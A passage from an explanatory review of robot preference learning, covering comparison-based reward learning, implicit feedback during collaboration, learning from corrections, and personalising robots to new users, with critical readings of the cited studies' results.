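The researchers added the system to two existing methods and tested it on six simulated tasks with doors, windows and a handle. It raised the average success rate from 54% to 97% with one method and from 53% to 86% with the other. They designed the selection to make comparisons easier for people, but a scripted teacher can judge two nearly identical segments as easily as any others. The results therefore suggest that the system learns more from each answer, but they don't show whether people would find its questions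 easier.

Cao and colleagues instead start the robot with a rough guess at the reward. The total reward is r⁰ + r′, where r⁰ is the guess, which stays fixed, and r′ is a correction that a network learns from comparisons. The guess can be a simple formula, such as the distance from the gripper to the object, code from a large language model, or a reward that software has estimated from demonstrations. When the scripted teacher answered a tenth as many questions as usual, the success rate of PEBBLE, the standard method they built on, fell below 60%. With the formula or the language model's code as the guess, the success rate stayed at 85% or more.

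A good starting guess also makes the robot less sensitive to wrong answers. When researchers made 10% of the teacher's answers wrong in a button-pressing task, an existing method's success rate dropped to 16%, compared with 99% when it started from the simple formula. With 15% of the answers wrong, the rates were 2% without the formula and 46% with it.

They also tested the method with five volunteers, who answered 400 questions about opening a window. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. However, the screen showed the total reward for each segment as a rough reference, so the volunteers may have partly followed those numbers. The researchers then trained policies in simulation with synthetic labels and transferred them to a real arm. After 800,000 steps of training, the arm succeeded in 95% of attempts at a pick-and-reach task, while PEBBLE never succeeded.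 The difference was much smaller in a pushing task, at 95% against PEBBLE's 90%.

People can also give reasons for their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared pairs of routes for a simulated off-road robot and ticked their reasons for preferring one, such as that it was smoother or kept a safe distance from obstacles. Trained on 350 comparisons, the network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The researchers also tried *regularisation*, which penalises rewards that are large or that change abruptly from one step to the next. The table gives the results for the higher of the two weights they tested for the learned reward. The last column shows the choices of three people who compared routes without knowing which method had produced them.

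| What shaped the learned reward | Reached the goal | Chosen in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and regularisation | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Asking people for reasons made the routes much more appealing, but regularisation helped at least as much and took no extra effort from anyone. At the lower weight, combining the two gave the highest success rate (78.3%, against 75.0% for regularisation alone). The benefit of asking for reasons is therefore uncertain, at least for a simple navigation task.

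A list of reasons, like a list of features, is limited to what the designer thinks of in advance. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name their own criteria. When a robot arm puts toast on a plate, one attempt might use the gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and another might use the spatula but drop the toast. It isn't obvious which is better overall, but it is easy to say which is more hygienic. A network takes a trajectory and a criterion written in words, and scores the trajectory on that criterion.

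For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers under 41 labels, or about five per pair. Across this and three other real tasks (folding shorts, setting a table and putting a cube in a particular bowl), the method's average performance was 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's, with 20 attempts per method. People's criteria changed as the robot improved. With the shorts, they first judged whether each fold happened, and later looked for wrinkles and poor alignment.

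Asking about separate criteria may work better partly because it collects more answers. When both methods had the same number of comparisons in a simulated task of putting objects in containers, the success rate was 84% with separate criteria and 79% with single overall preferences, a difference within the margin of error. Torne and colleagues report that people gave each label about 50% faster with separate criteria. But with five labels per pair, each pair still takes roughly two and a half to three and a half times as long as it would with a single overall preference.

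Keeping a separate score for each criterion also lets different people ask the robot for more of one thing without retraining it. In a simulated peg task, the demonstrations included fast placements only on the left peg, but the robot learned to place a part quickly on the right one. At a workbench, one worker might ask for speed and another for care, as long as the people who labelled the data judged both.

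### Effort, interfaces and visible progress

The number of comparisons matters because people have to watch the robot before they can answer. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), each participant made 75 comparisons in a session of about an hour, which also included questionnaires. At that rate, the 5,000 comparisons on the standard schedule would take 67 hours, and the 400 that Cao and colleagues' volunteers answered would take more than five. Shorter clips would reduce these times, but a worker is unlikely to spend days teaching a robot to hand her parts.

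De Heuvel and colleagues wanted to know whether how people watch a robot changes which behaviour they prefer. They showed 31 people pairs of simulated journeys in which a robot drove past a person and some obstacles. Everyone judged the same 25 pairs three times, once in virtual reality (VR), once in a video from above and once in a video from the person's point of view, which produced 2,325 choices. People felt more confident in their judgements in VR, and 91% ranked it as their first choice of interface.

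For any two interfaces, people made the same choice 67% to 69% of the time. The researchers conclude that preferences can change with the interface and that anyone collecting them should use only one. But inconsistent answers alone could produce similar numbers. If someone picks the option they like better 81% of the time, two independent answers to the same question will agree 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²). To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to repeat some questions in the same interface.

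When people changed their minds between VR and video, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter routes in the videos, and some of those routes passed closer to the person. The researchers didn't test this pattern statistically. They then trained a policy on the choices from each interface. The VR policy kept at least 1.33 metres from the person on average, compared with 1.20 metres for the policy from the overhead video, and was just as fast. Training varies from run to run, so this isn't strong evidence. But people may plausibly underestimate how close a robot will feel when they see it from above, and a designer who learned w from overhead video might set it too low.

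If the 81% figure is about right, people's answers are wrong nearly a fifth of the time. In Cao and colleagues' button-pressing task, 10% wrong answers were enough to ruin the existing method, and with 15% even the version that started from the simple formula succeeded less than half the time. But people probably make most of their mistakes when the options are nearly equal, and these mistakes do less harm than those about options that differ widely.

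People may also lose patience if the robot doesn't seem to be learning. Dennler and colleagues show that this can happen when the robot chooses questions purely for information. It looks for options that it scores equally but that differ as much as possible, and these tend to lie about halfway between the best and worst behaviour it could show. As the robot learns what the person wants, its scores move closer to hers, so she keeps seeing options she finds mediocre.

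Another method, CMA-ES, draws options at random from around its current best guess and moves the guess towards the ones the person ranks highly. The options get better over time, but they often look so similar that people struggle to rank them. Dennler and colleagues combine the two ideas in CMA-ES-IG, which draws many options around the current guess, groups similar ones, and shows the person the middle of each group. In their tests with real robots, non-expert users preferred this method for finding behaviour they liked.

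Wilde and colleagues' system shows users progress more simply. Each question offers two paths for a journey, and one is always the best found so far. The user can see this path improve, and the robot can use it while the questions continue.

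## How can a robot learn preferences while the work is going on?

Many methods for teaching robots assume that teaching is the person's only job. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider this impractical when the person is also doing part of the task. Constant requests for feedback can frustrate people, and they may give less of it as they work. If the lamp worker answered questions at the pace of de Heuvel and colleagues' participants, three answers could take her longer than finishing a lamp, and she would have to look away from the lamp to give them.

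The robot can also learn from the work itself. If the worker reaches for the switch while the socket lies next to it, she shows something about the order she likes without spending time on teaching. Researchers call this *implicit feedback*, behaviour that has another purpose but from which the robot can infer a preference. A button press or an answer to a question is *explicit feedback*, which people give to teach the robot.

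### Behaviour as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to treat all these signals alike. The robot regards whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and applies the noisy-choice model to that set. With more than two options, the model becomes

P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

where c is the option she chose and the sum covers every option c′ that she had. The kinds of feedback then differ mainly in what the options are.

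| What the person does | What she could have chosen |
|---|---|
| Picks one of two videos | Either video |
| Fits the switch | Any action open to her at that moment |
| Presses "good" after the arm fetches the switch | Anything the arm could have fetched |
| Pushes the arm onto a new path | Any path she could have pushed it onto, or the one it was on |
| Lets the arm carry on | Stopping it or leaving it alone |

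Some of these choices are much more informative than others. Suppose a pizza needs five more ingredients, and the robot gives each a 20% probability of being the one the cook wants next. Let β be 1, and let the ingredient she wants add 1 to the reward. If all five are on the table and she reaches for the olives, the probability that she wanted olives next rises to 40%. If the robot instead brings mushrooms and she presses a button to complain, the probability for mushrooms drops only to 15% and each of the others rises to 21%, because the robot learns only that another ingredient would have been better, not which one.

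The robot also has to know which options the person had. If olives are the only ingredient within reach, the cook may add them because she has nothing else to add. A robot that assumes she could have taken any of the five ingredients will infer a preference for olives that she may not have.

### Learning from actions and buttons together

Candon and colleagues' method, which they call PIE, combines a person's own actions with button presses about the robot's. It is for jobs with fixed roles. In their pizza task, a robot arm passes ingredients from a storage area and the person assembles the pizza. Both know which ingredients the pizza needs, but only the person knows how they would like to go about it. The reward is

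R = R_goal + γ·R_pref

where γ sets how much the preference counts compared with the goal (it isn't a discount factor here). Each part splits into a term for the robot and a term for the person. The preference part is

R_pref = w·φ_R(s, a_R) + w·φ_H(s, a_H)

where φ_R and φ_H are the features of the robot's action and the person's action, and w is a list of weights. The weights are the same in both terms, which is what allows the robot to learn from watching. In the lamp job, a positive weight on "switch before socket" makes the worker more likely to fit the switch first, and it also makes fetching the switch first the better action for the arm. When she picks up the switch, the robot learns about its own job from how she does hers.

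The method turns each piece of feedback into a set of accepted actions and a set of rejected ones. When the person acts, the robot accepts that action and rejects everything else she could have done. When she presses the button for acceptable behaviour, it accepts its own last action and rejects its alternatives. When she presses the other button, it rejects its last action and accepts the alternatives. The likelihood of a list of weights is then

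L(w) = Π [Σ exp(β̂·R(s, a)) over accepted actions / Σ exp(β̂·R(s, a)) over all actions]

where Π means multiplying the results for every piece of feedback so far. R is the person's part of the reward for her own actions and the robot's part for button presses, and β̂ is the robot's assumption about how reliable that kind of feedback is. The software keeps many guesses at w, adjusts each to increase the likelihood, and uses their average.

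For example, suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the worker preferring the switch first and the socket first. It brings the socket, she presses the button to complain, and then she fits the switch as soon as it arrives, leaving the socket on the bench. If each signal has a probability of 0.73 under "switch first" and 0.27 under "socket first", the two together raise the probability of "switch first" to 0.88, compared with 0.73 from the button press alone.

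### Results with simulated and real cooks

In the pizza task, w has eight weights. Six concern the order of ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and two concern how many ingredients may be on the shared workspace at once. Candon and colleagues first simulated 100 collaborations of ten pizzas each. They then ran a study with 21 people, who made a practice pizza and three more with a real arm. The table shows the final results. The error is the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones, and a conflict is a robot action that is suboptimal under the person's true preferences.

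| Feedback the robot used | Error, simulated | Error, real people | Conflicts, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| Actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

In simulation, using both signals was clearly better than using either alone (p < .0001 for the effect of feedback type). But the simulated cooks pressed a button after every robot action and never pressed the wrong one. The error for buttons alone is also an average over three values of β, and at the lowest value the robot treated these correct presses as nearly random. Without that value, the error for buttons alone works out at roughly 0.15, still well above the 0.08 or 0.09 with both signals.

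With real people, the effect of feedback type on the error was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The robot made slightly fewer conflicting actions when it learned from actions alone than when it learned from both actions and buttons. Candon and colleagues report no test of the conflict rates, and a gap of three percentage points is too small to mean much with 21 people. The results give stronger evidence that buttons alone are a poor source than that adding buttons to actions helps.

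A robot that conflicts with someone's preferences in more than a third of its actions isn't yet a good partner, although this one had only three pizzas to learn from. The test otherwise favoured the robot. Participants picked their preference from a list, and the experimenter went through hypothetical situations with them to make sure they understood it. The robot's features therefore covered exactly what each person was trying to do. A cook at home might have only a vague preference, or one that nobody has listed.

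During the session, the arm chose its actions based only on the goal. The researchers estimated people's preferences from the recordings afterwards, so nobody in the study worked with a robot that had learned their preferences. The researchers didn't test whether the learning made the work faster. They suggest that even a small reduction in conflicts could improve the team's performance, which is plausible if people wait or put ingredients back after a conflict.

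### When the robot misjudges how reliable people are

The method has one β̂ for actions and another for button presses because people may be more careful with one than the other. As with comparisons, too high a value makes the robot overconfident, while too low a value only makes it learn more slowly. With the five ingredients above, someone whose true β is 1 picks the ingredient she wants only 40% of the time, but a robot that assumes β̂ = 10 will be more than 99.9% sure of her preference after a single action.

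Candon and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the simulated robot a wrong value for actions. The error rose in most cases, especially when the person's true β was 1 and the robot assumed 10. A wrong value for button presses mattered less, raising the average error from 0.10 to 0.12. For the real participants, the researchers estimated both values from the practice pizza. One pizza isn't much data, and people may be less consistent while they are still getting used to the robot.

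### Preferences about who does what

Using the same weights for both partners can make the robot misapply a preference about the division of work. If someone dislikes handling onions, a robot that copies the preference will avoid them too, although she probably wants the robot to handle them. The designer can prevent this by giving the robot's feature the opposite sign, but must anticipate the problem to do so.

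Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023) study such preferences in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*. According to Candon and colleagues, the preferences in that work concern the person's own contribution to the task, and the robot has its own reward. Such a robot might learn that someone wants to place all the screws and still place some itself if that increased its reward. The robot in the pizza task has no reward of its own and has to follow the person's preferences about the whole collaboration.

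In *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (2017), Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes also learned preferences about the whole team's behaviour, in jobs where the partners act at the same time and their actions take different lengths of time. In their example, a two-armed robot helps someone build a toolbox from five pieces. One arm passes pieces while the other holds them steady for screwing. The planner decides only which activity to start next, or to wait until one of the current activities ends.

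Every decision d in state s has a value Q(s, d), which is the total reward the team can expect if it makes that decision and then continues as well as possible. Munzer and colleagues write this as

Q_full = Q_task + Q_p

where the planner calculates Q_task from the task and learns Q_p from the person. Suppose that passing the next panel and holding the current one are both worth 10 for the task, but the worker likes an uncluttered bench. If the robot has learned a Q_p of −1 for passing a panel so early, it holds the current one instead. If all the robot's options are worth less than the worker's best one, it waits and leaves the next move to her.

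When the robot starts a wrong activity, the person tells it which decision would have been right. The robot adds this correction to its records, along with the decisions that nobody corrected, and relearns Q_p after each toolbox. It can also announce an activity and wait for approval. In simulation, asking for approval reduced the amount of feedback for the toolbox, because a piece that arrives too early leads to further mistakes. It helped less in stacking coloured blocks, where one wrong block rarely led to another.

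For the real robot, Munzer and colleagues combined the two approaches. The software learned Q_p 25 times, each from a random three quarters of the data, and asked the user only when the 25 versions suggested that its best guess might be wrong. The user gave 19 pieces of feedback while building the first toolbox and only 5 for the fourth, even though the fourth began with one piece already on the bench. The drop is encouraging, but it comes from a single user who followed a set plan, and the researchers counted feedback without timing the work.

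Munzer and colleagues define a preference as a choice among the optimal ways of doing the task. Candon and colleagues also assume that preferences don't conflict with the goal. So neither method accounts for someone who prefers a slower way. To accommodate that person, the designer would have to set a penalty for the delay, as Gombolay and colleagues did with their schedules.

### What people correct and what they let pass

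Corrections are harder to interpret than they look. A robot that learns from them usually assumes that people step in when it is about to make a mistake and leave it alone otherwise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into its matching hole, and could push the arm to a better place. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and in only 25% for the rest.

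People with the poor robot failed to correct 11% of its mistakes, compared with 3% for people with the good one. People with the good robot stepped in unnecessarily more often, during 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2% for people with the poor one. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust a good robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

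The robot therefore has to consider its own record before it treats silence as approval. Of the poor robot's 64 attempts, 48 would have failed. People let about 5 of those pass, along with nearly all of the 16 good ones, so about a quarter of the attempts that nobody corrected were mistakes. The same calculation gives about 1% for the good robot. Wang and colleagues report 4% for the poor robot and 7% for the good one, and conclude that silence is less reliable with a good robot, but those figures don't fit their other results. If the calculation is right, silence is least informative when a robot has just started to learn what someone wants, because it makes the most mistakes then.

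A robot can still learn a person's preferences if some of its mistakes go uncorrected. In Munzer and colleagues' simulations, it did so when the person ignored 40% of its wrong decisions, though it needed more feedback in the long run. The simulated person ignored mistakes at random, but real people may consistently overlook the same small annoyance, and the robot would then learn that they like it.

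### Getting more out of each correction

When people correct a robot only occasionally, it helps to learn as much as possible from each correction. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use both what the person changed and when they stepped in. Their software compares the corrected path with the planned one at 30 matching points and assumes that the person prefers the corrected path at each point. For the timing, it assumes that the person liked each moment of the robot's behaviour less than the one before, until they intervened.

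This method produces dozens of comparisons from one push. Wang and Fitzgerald tested it on 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm moving objects. Comparisons with the planned path worked well for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Comparisons between moments before the push were better for predicting when someone would step in. A model that used both kinds did well at both tasks but wasn't significantly better at either than the best model that used only one.

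The combined model did about as well with people it hadn't seen in training. That would help a robot that meets a new person, but it also suggests that the model learned what most people want from a moving arm rather than what sets one person apart. Where an object should go is also a task goal. The software only analysed recorded corrections, so it is unclear whether a robot using it would need fewer of them. The assumption about timing may also need adjusting for how good the robot is. In the experiment with the good and poor robots, people stepped in with about 15% of the path left when the robot was good and moved directly or made its aim clear, but with only about 4% left when it was poor.

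Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, instead apply each correction to predicted future positions as well. Their software shows a person where a simulated car will be over the next second if it continues its current action. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over. The software then assumes that the person would also prefer their own action to the car's at the next few predicted positions, and trains the policy on these comparisons.

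With a real person supervising, the car completed 76% of its test drives after about 12 minutes of training, compared with 46% for the best of the other methods. The person was in control for 29% of the training, compared with 49% under that method. Looking further ahead helped only up to a point, because a correction that is right now may be wrong a moment later. The best setting in the driving test was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

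A robot arm at a workbench could use the same idea. When a worker pushes it away from her face, it could keep its distance at the next few points on its path as well as at the point where she pushed. But the driver in the simulator had nothing else to do, and most people agree that a car shouldn't crash. A worker who is fitting a switch may not notice the arm until it is too close, and she and her colleague may disagree about what counts as too close.

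### Asking only when the answer will be used

Sometimes the robot still has to ask. In the two-part job, a question was worthwhile if it took less time than the mistakes it prevented. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, a planner that chooses questions over a whole series of tasks. The robot can also ask the person to teach it a skill or to do a task themselves. COIL assigns a cost to each request and to each task the robot does. In most of the tests, the cost is 80 when the person does a task, 20 when they state a preference and 10 when the robot does a task. Teaching a skill has a cost of 50, 100 or 200, depending on how hard the person finds it.

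Suppose a mug comes along a conveyor belt, and the robot can't yet pick up mugs and doesn't know which bin they belong in. If teaching the robot to pick up mugs carries a penalty of 100, the total penalty is 130 for learning the skill and the preference and then packing the mug, compared with 80 for leaving the mug to the person. The robot shouldn't ask which bin she prefers, because she will be packing the mug herself. If a second mug is coming, the total is 140 for learning and 160 for leaving both mugs to her, so the robot should ask. If the teaching penalty is 200, learning is worthwhile only when there are at least four mugs.

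This resembles the problem of deciding where to build warehouses. Each warehouse costs money to open but can then serve many customers, just as one lesson can serve many later mugs. Good approximate methods already exist for the warehouse problem, and COIL uses one to find a plan. To decide whether to ask about a preference, COIL makes a new plan for each possible answer and averages the plans' costs, weighted by how likely each answer is. It asks the question when this average plus the cost of asking is no more than the cost of the current plan.

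Vats and colleagues tested COIL on a real conveyor with sequences of 20 objects, lowering the cost of having the person do a task to 50. Over four sequences, COIL asked about preferences 1.5 times on average, while a method that asked whenever it was unsure did so 14 times. The total cost was 870 with COIL and 1,075 with the other method. The researchers describe this as a 23% reduction, but it is 19%. In a fifth sequence, the robot couldn't learn to pick up a shiny white mug, and COIL left all the mugs to the person instead of asking for more lessons.

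The researchers chose these costs instead of measuring time or collecting ratings of effort. The person packed about 12 of the 20 objects with COIL and about 10 with the other method. Someone who hates packing and doesn't mind questions might prefer the other method despite its higher score, unless the costs reflected those preferences. COIL also has to know in advance which objects are coming, which is reasonable with a production schedule but not in a kitchen.

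### When the reason isn't among the robot's features

All these methods can misread a person's action when the robot cannot represent the reason for it. Suppose the only features the robot considers are the time its arm takes and the arm's distance from the worker. She pushes the arm aside because it is about to pass over an open pot of glue, and the new path happens to be further from her. The robot concludes that she wants more distance and takes a wide route with every part. If each detour takes 15 seconds, as in the earlier example, the detours for a four-part lamp take a minute in total, although she only wanted the arm to avoid one spot.

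In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates how confident it should be that its current model can explain a correction. If no weights explain the correction well, the robot can treat it as though β were low and barely change its weights. For example, if the worker pushes the arm upwards, making the journey longer without moving the arm further from her, neither feature explains the push, and the robot can leave its weights alone.

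This stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it to avoid the glue, so she will have to push the robot again next time. It also doesn't help in the original case, where her push increased the distance and so fits the wrong explanation. The robot needs a new feature to do better. Candon and colleagues suggest that future robots could learn which features matter to people instead of starting with a fixed list. The worker could also give her reason, as people did when they named their own criteria in Torne and colleagues' experiments, but she may not think to if the problem with the glue seems obvious to her.

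### When preferences change during the job

People also change their minds. PIE keeps all the feedback it receives and gives old and new feedback the same weight, while Vats and colleagues acknowledge that their planner assumes preferences stay the same. Suppose a robot counts how often the lamp worker fits the switch first. After 30 lamps, she decides she would rather start with the socket. The robot will need another 30 lamps before the counts are equal. If each wrong part wastes 10 seconds, she loses five minutes.

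The robot can adapt faster if it gradually forgets old evidence. Suppose it reduces the weight of all that evidence by 20% after every lamp. The 30 switch-first lamps then count for only about 5, and the robot changes its estimate after four socket-first lamps, so she loses 40 seconds. But it would also change its estimate if she started with the socket four times because the switches had arrived late. Faster forgetting helps the robot notice a real change sooner, but it also limits how sure the robot can become of anything.

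An apparent change may also be a stable preference that depends on something the robot doesn't record. The worker might start with the socket every afternoon, when her shoulder gets stiff. A robot that forgets older choices will be wrong at the start of every afternoon and again the next morning, while one that records the time of day can learn the pattern. Another possibility is that she has got used to whatever the robot brings.

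The robot can't always tell these explanations apart by watching, but it doesn't have to wait for four lamps. After one or two surprises, it could ask whether she wants the socket first from now on. If the question takes 5 seconds, as in the pen-fetching study, asking takes less time than bringing the wrong part again.

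## How can a robot suit a new person without hundreds of questions?

A worker on her first day has answered no questions and corrected no mistakes, so a robot that learns only from her starts with no data on her preferences. Collecting that data can take a long time. For *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected 200 comparisons from each of eight people for an arm that feeds them with a spoon. At the pace of de Heuvel and colleagues' sessions, 200 comparisons would take each person more than two and a half hours. The obvious shortcut is to use what other people have already taught the robot.

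### When the average suits nobody

Suppose workers assemble a cabinet with two doors and two drawers. Half of them fit both doors first, the other half fit both drawers first, and everyone fits the left of each pair before the right. The left door comes first for one group and third for the other, so its average position is 2. The left drawer also averages 2, and the right door and right drawer both average 3. A robot that follows these averages might bring the parts in the order door, drawer, door, drawer, which nobody uses.

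Suppose that the robot takes 30 seconds to fetch a part and the worker takes 20 to fit it, as in the lamp job, and that workers stick to their own order.

| What the robot brings | Doors-first workers finish at | Drawers-first workers finish at | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, drawer, door, drawer | 150 s | 180 s | 165 s |
| Both doors, then both drawers | 140 s | 180 s | 160 s |
| Each worker's own order | 140 s | 140 s | 140 s |

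The compromise is slower on average than ignoring half the workers. A reward function estimated from everyone's comparisons has a similar problem. If half the workers choose doors first and half choose drawers first, the noisy-choice model gives both orders the same reward, just as it would if no one cared which came first.

Giving each person their own robot policy avoids this but has a drawback besides the questions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that US rules for medical exoskeletons require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer would struggle to do all that for each wearer's policy.

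### Placing a newcomer in a group

People may vary less in how they do a task than the number of possible step orders suggests. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (2021), Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues watched people build an IKEA bookcase with 17 parts and 32 connections. The connections can be made in more than 24! orders (about 6 × 10²³), but 14 of the 18 people who finished made all the board-to-board connections one after another.

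The software separates what the person has to do, such as attaching a shelf, from what the robot could do, such as bringing it. It then merges consecutive connections that need the same kinds of parts into an *event*. Attaching the shelves in a different order counts as the same event, because the robot brings shelves either way. To compare two people, the software counts the additions, deletions and one-place shifts needed to turn one person's sequence of events into the other's. It groups people whose sequences differ by few of these changes.

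A second round of grouping sorts people by how they carried out each event. Some people attached every shelf to the boards on one side before starting on the other side, so they needed a new shelf after two connections. Others attached each shelf on both sides before moving to the next, so they needed a new one after four.

To place a newcomer, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

P(group | events so far) ∝ P(events so far | group) · P(group)

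The last term is the group's share of earlier people, and the term before it is the share of the group's members who began the same way as the new person. Suppose earlier workers fall into groups of 9, 6 and 3, and the newcomer starts with the boards. If everyone in the first group started with the boards, but only 2 people in the second group and nobody in the third did, the probability that she belongs to the first group is 82%.

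Nemlekar and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one person at a time and predicting what the robot should bring them next. Grouping people by their individual connections was 69% accurate. Grouping by events raised accuracy to 80% (p = .004), and the second round raised it to 82% (p = .03). These figures include steps at which the robot should bring nothing. With 17 parts and 32 steps, there are at least 15 such steps, so a robot that never brought anything would be right at least 47% of the time.

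In an online assembly game, the 52 people who finished took 17% less time on average when the software predicted and supplied the parts than when they had no help (p = .036). But supplying parts in one fixed order might have saved nearly as much time, because having any parts supplied probably saves time and the game had only one main order of events, with two variations in how people attached the shelves. The researchers used the real arm only in a demonstration, in which two people followed instructions to work in different ways.

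A robot could also learn how a person works on one product and apply that to another. After a worker builds a small practice shelf, for example, the robot could assume that she will handle the same events in the same way on the full bookcase. Nemlekar and colleagues proposed this but left testing it to future work. It depends on people approaching short and long jobs in the same way, and someone who gives little thought to the order of steps in a five-minute job may plan an hour-long one more carefully.

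### A few reward functions for many people

Sorting people by their actions works when the robot can watch them do the whole job. PREC, a system from Kim and colleagues, instead sorts people by their opinions of the robot's behaviour. Each person watches short clips and labels each one good or bad. The designer chooses the number of groups, and each group gets its own reward function and policy.

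PREC first trains a network on everyone's clips, without the labels, to predict what happens next, which gives it a compact description of the robot's behaviour that wrong labels can't distort. It then alternates between assigning each person to the reward function that best explains their labels and retraining each function on the labels of the people assigned to it. If two functions are equally likely beforehand, and someone's five labels each have a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.5 under the second, that person belongs to the first with a probability of 91%. Each function also learns from everyone else's labels at 5% of the normal weight, which stops a few odd labels from distorting the function when its group is very small.

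Kim and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and hopping robots with 30 simulated users. Each user cared to a different degree about three things, such as saving energy, staying upright and keeping a regular gait. With 50 labels per user, PREC sorted them into two groups only slightly better than the alternatives did. With five groups it did much better, scoring 0.54 on a measure of how well separated the groups are, compared with 0.27 for the next best method. (The highest possible score is 1.)

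The researchers also varied the number of labels in the hopping task. With 10 to 50 labels per user, the group policies suited users better than one policy for everybody or one for each user. With 500, individual policies gave the highest average satisfaction. So grouping helps most with someone the robot has just met, and a robot that works with the same person for months could eventually move to an individual policy.

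The 30 users were simulated, and all of them had supplied labels before the groups were formed. The test therefore shows how well PREC works for users whose data it already has. PREC could place a newcomer by the same rule, but the researchers didn't measure how many labels that would take.

### A hidden variable for each person

A robot that sorts people into groups has to pick one group even for someone who falls between two. *Variational preference learning* (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead places each person on one or more continuous scales. The person's position is a hidden variable, z, and the reward depends on both z and the robot's behaviour. One network learns from many people's comparisons how z should change the reward, and another estimates a new person's z from a few of their answers.

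A robot can ask a new worker fewer questions when earlier workers' preferences tended to go together. If nearly all the earlier workers who wanted the arm further away also wanted it to move slowly, the robot can use one answer about distance to guess the preferred speed as well. That guess will be wrong for a worker who wants the arm to be distant and fast, so the robot will start out too slow for them.

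Kim and colleagues found that PREC generally did better than a version of VPL when there were few labels. They argue that 50 or 100 labels are too few to pin down a person's z. However, they adapted VPL themselves to a setting it wasn't designed for, replacing its comparisons with good-or-bad labels and simplifying how it estimates z. Thirty people may also be too few to learn which differences between people z should represent. The result is a reason to be careful with VPL when data are scarce, but it doesn't establish which approach is better for real users.

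Another approach, a form of *meta-learning*, is to choose a starting point from which the robot can adapt quickly, even if it suits nobody. Suppose half of the workers want the arm to stay 0.2 metres away, half want 0.8, and each correction closes half of the remaining gap. After one correction, a robot that starts at 0.5 metres is within 0.15 metres of what any worker wants, while one that starts at 0.2 metres is still 0.3 metres too close for those who want 0.8.

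In *Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments*, Huang, Luo and Liu (2021) used meta-learning to help five simulated drones adapt to the person supervising their search of an earthquake site. The person can tell the drones to increase or decrease their speed, height, spacing or distance from obstacles. About 20 volunteers helped define three types of user (aggressive, medium and reserved), from which the researchers generated about 20,000 simulated preferences. After two updates, the prediction error on 30 further examples was below 0.05 with meta-learning and above 0.05 without it. Since the training data came from only three types of user, the test provides little evidence of how quickly the drones would adapt to someone unusual.

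Hidden variables can also carry preferences from one task to another. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from 100 labelled comparisons on each of several earlier tasks and needs none on the new one. It represents each comparison by the difference between the two trajectories, then matches unlabelled pairs from the new task to similar pairs from the old ones. If 70% of a new pair's matches favour the first trajectory, the system labels the first as preferred and gives that label a weight of 0.7. It reduces the weight further if the new pair looks unlike any pair from the old tasks.

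In simulated tasks such as opening a door, the resulting robots did as well as or better than ones trained with correct labels for the new task. When the earlier labels came from a different robot, performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. But the researchers judged the manipulation tasks by success rates, which again reflect the task goal more than how a particular person wants the task done. A worker's preferences for speed or distance may carry over less well.

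### Learning what people notice

A robot that uses groups or a hidden variable still can't learn about anything its features leave out. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) found that robots can learn better features from how people, without being asked, look through the options and try the interesting ones.

In their first study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds lost items. They chose from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements, for example to show that the robot was searching. The interface displayed up to 100 options at a time, and people could test any of them on the robot. The software treats the options they tested as alike and the ones they ignored as alike. From two behaviours of one kind (A and P) and one of the other kind (N), it calculates the error

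max[d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0]

where d is the squared distance between two behaviours' features and α is a margin. With α = 1, suppose A and P are 0.5 apart and N is 1 away from A. The error is 0.5, so the software adjusts the features to bring A and P together or push N away. Once N is at least 1.5 away, the error is zero.

People took about 9 seconds to try out a behaviour and 27 to answer a query by choosing the best of three. Each trial may reveal less than an answer does, since people sometimes tried behaviours only to see what the robot could do. But they ran these trials for their own purposes, and on average each person tried 73 behaviours and answered only 15 queries.

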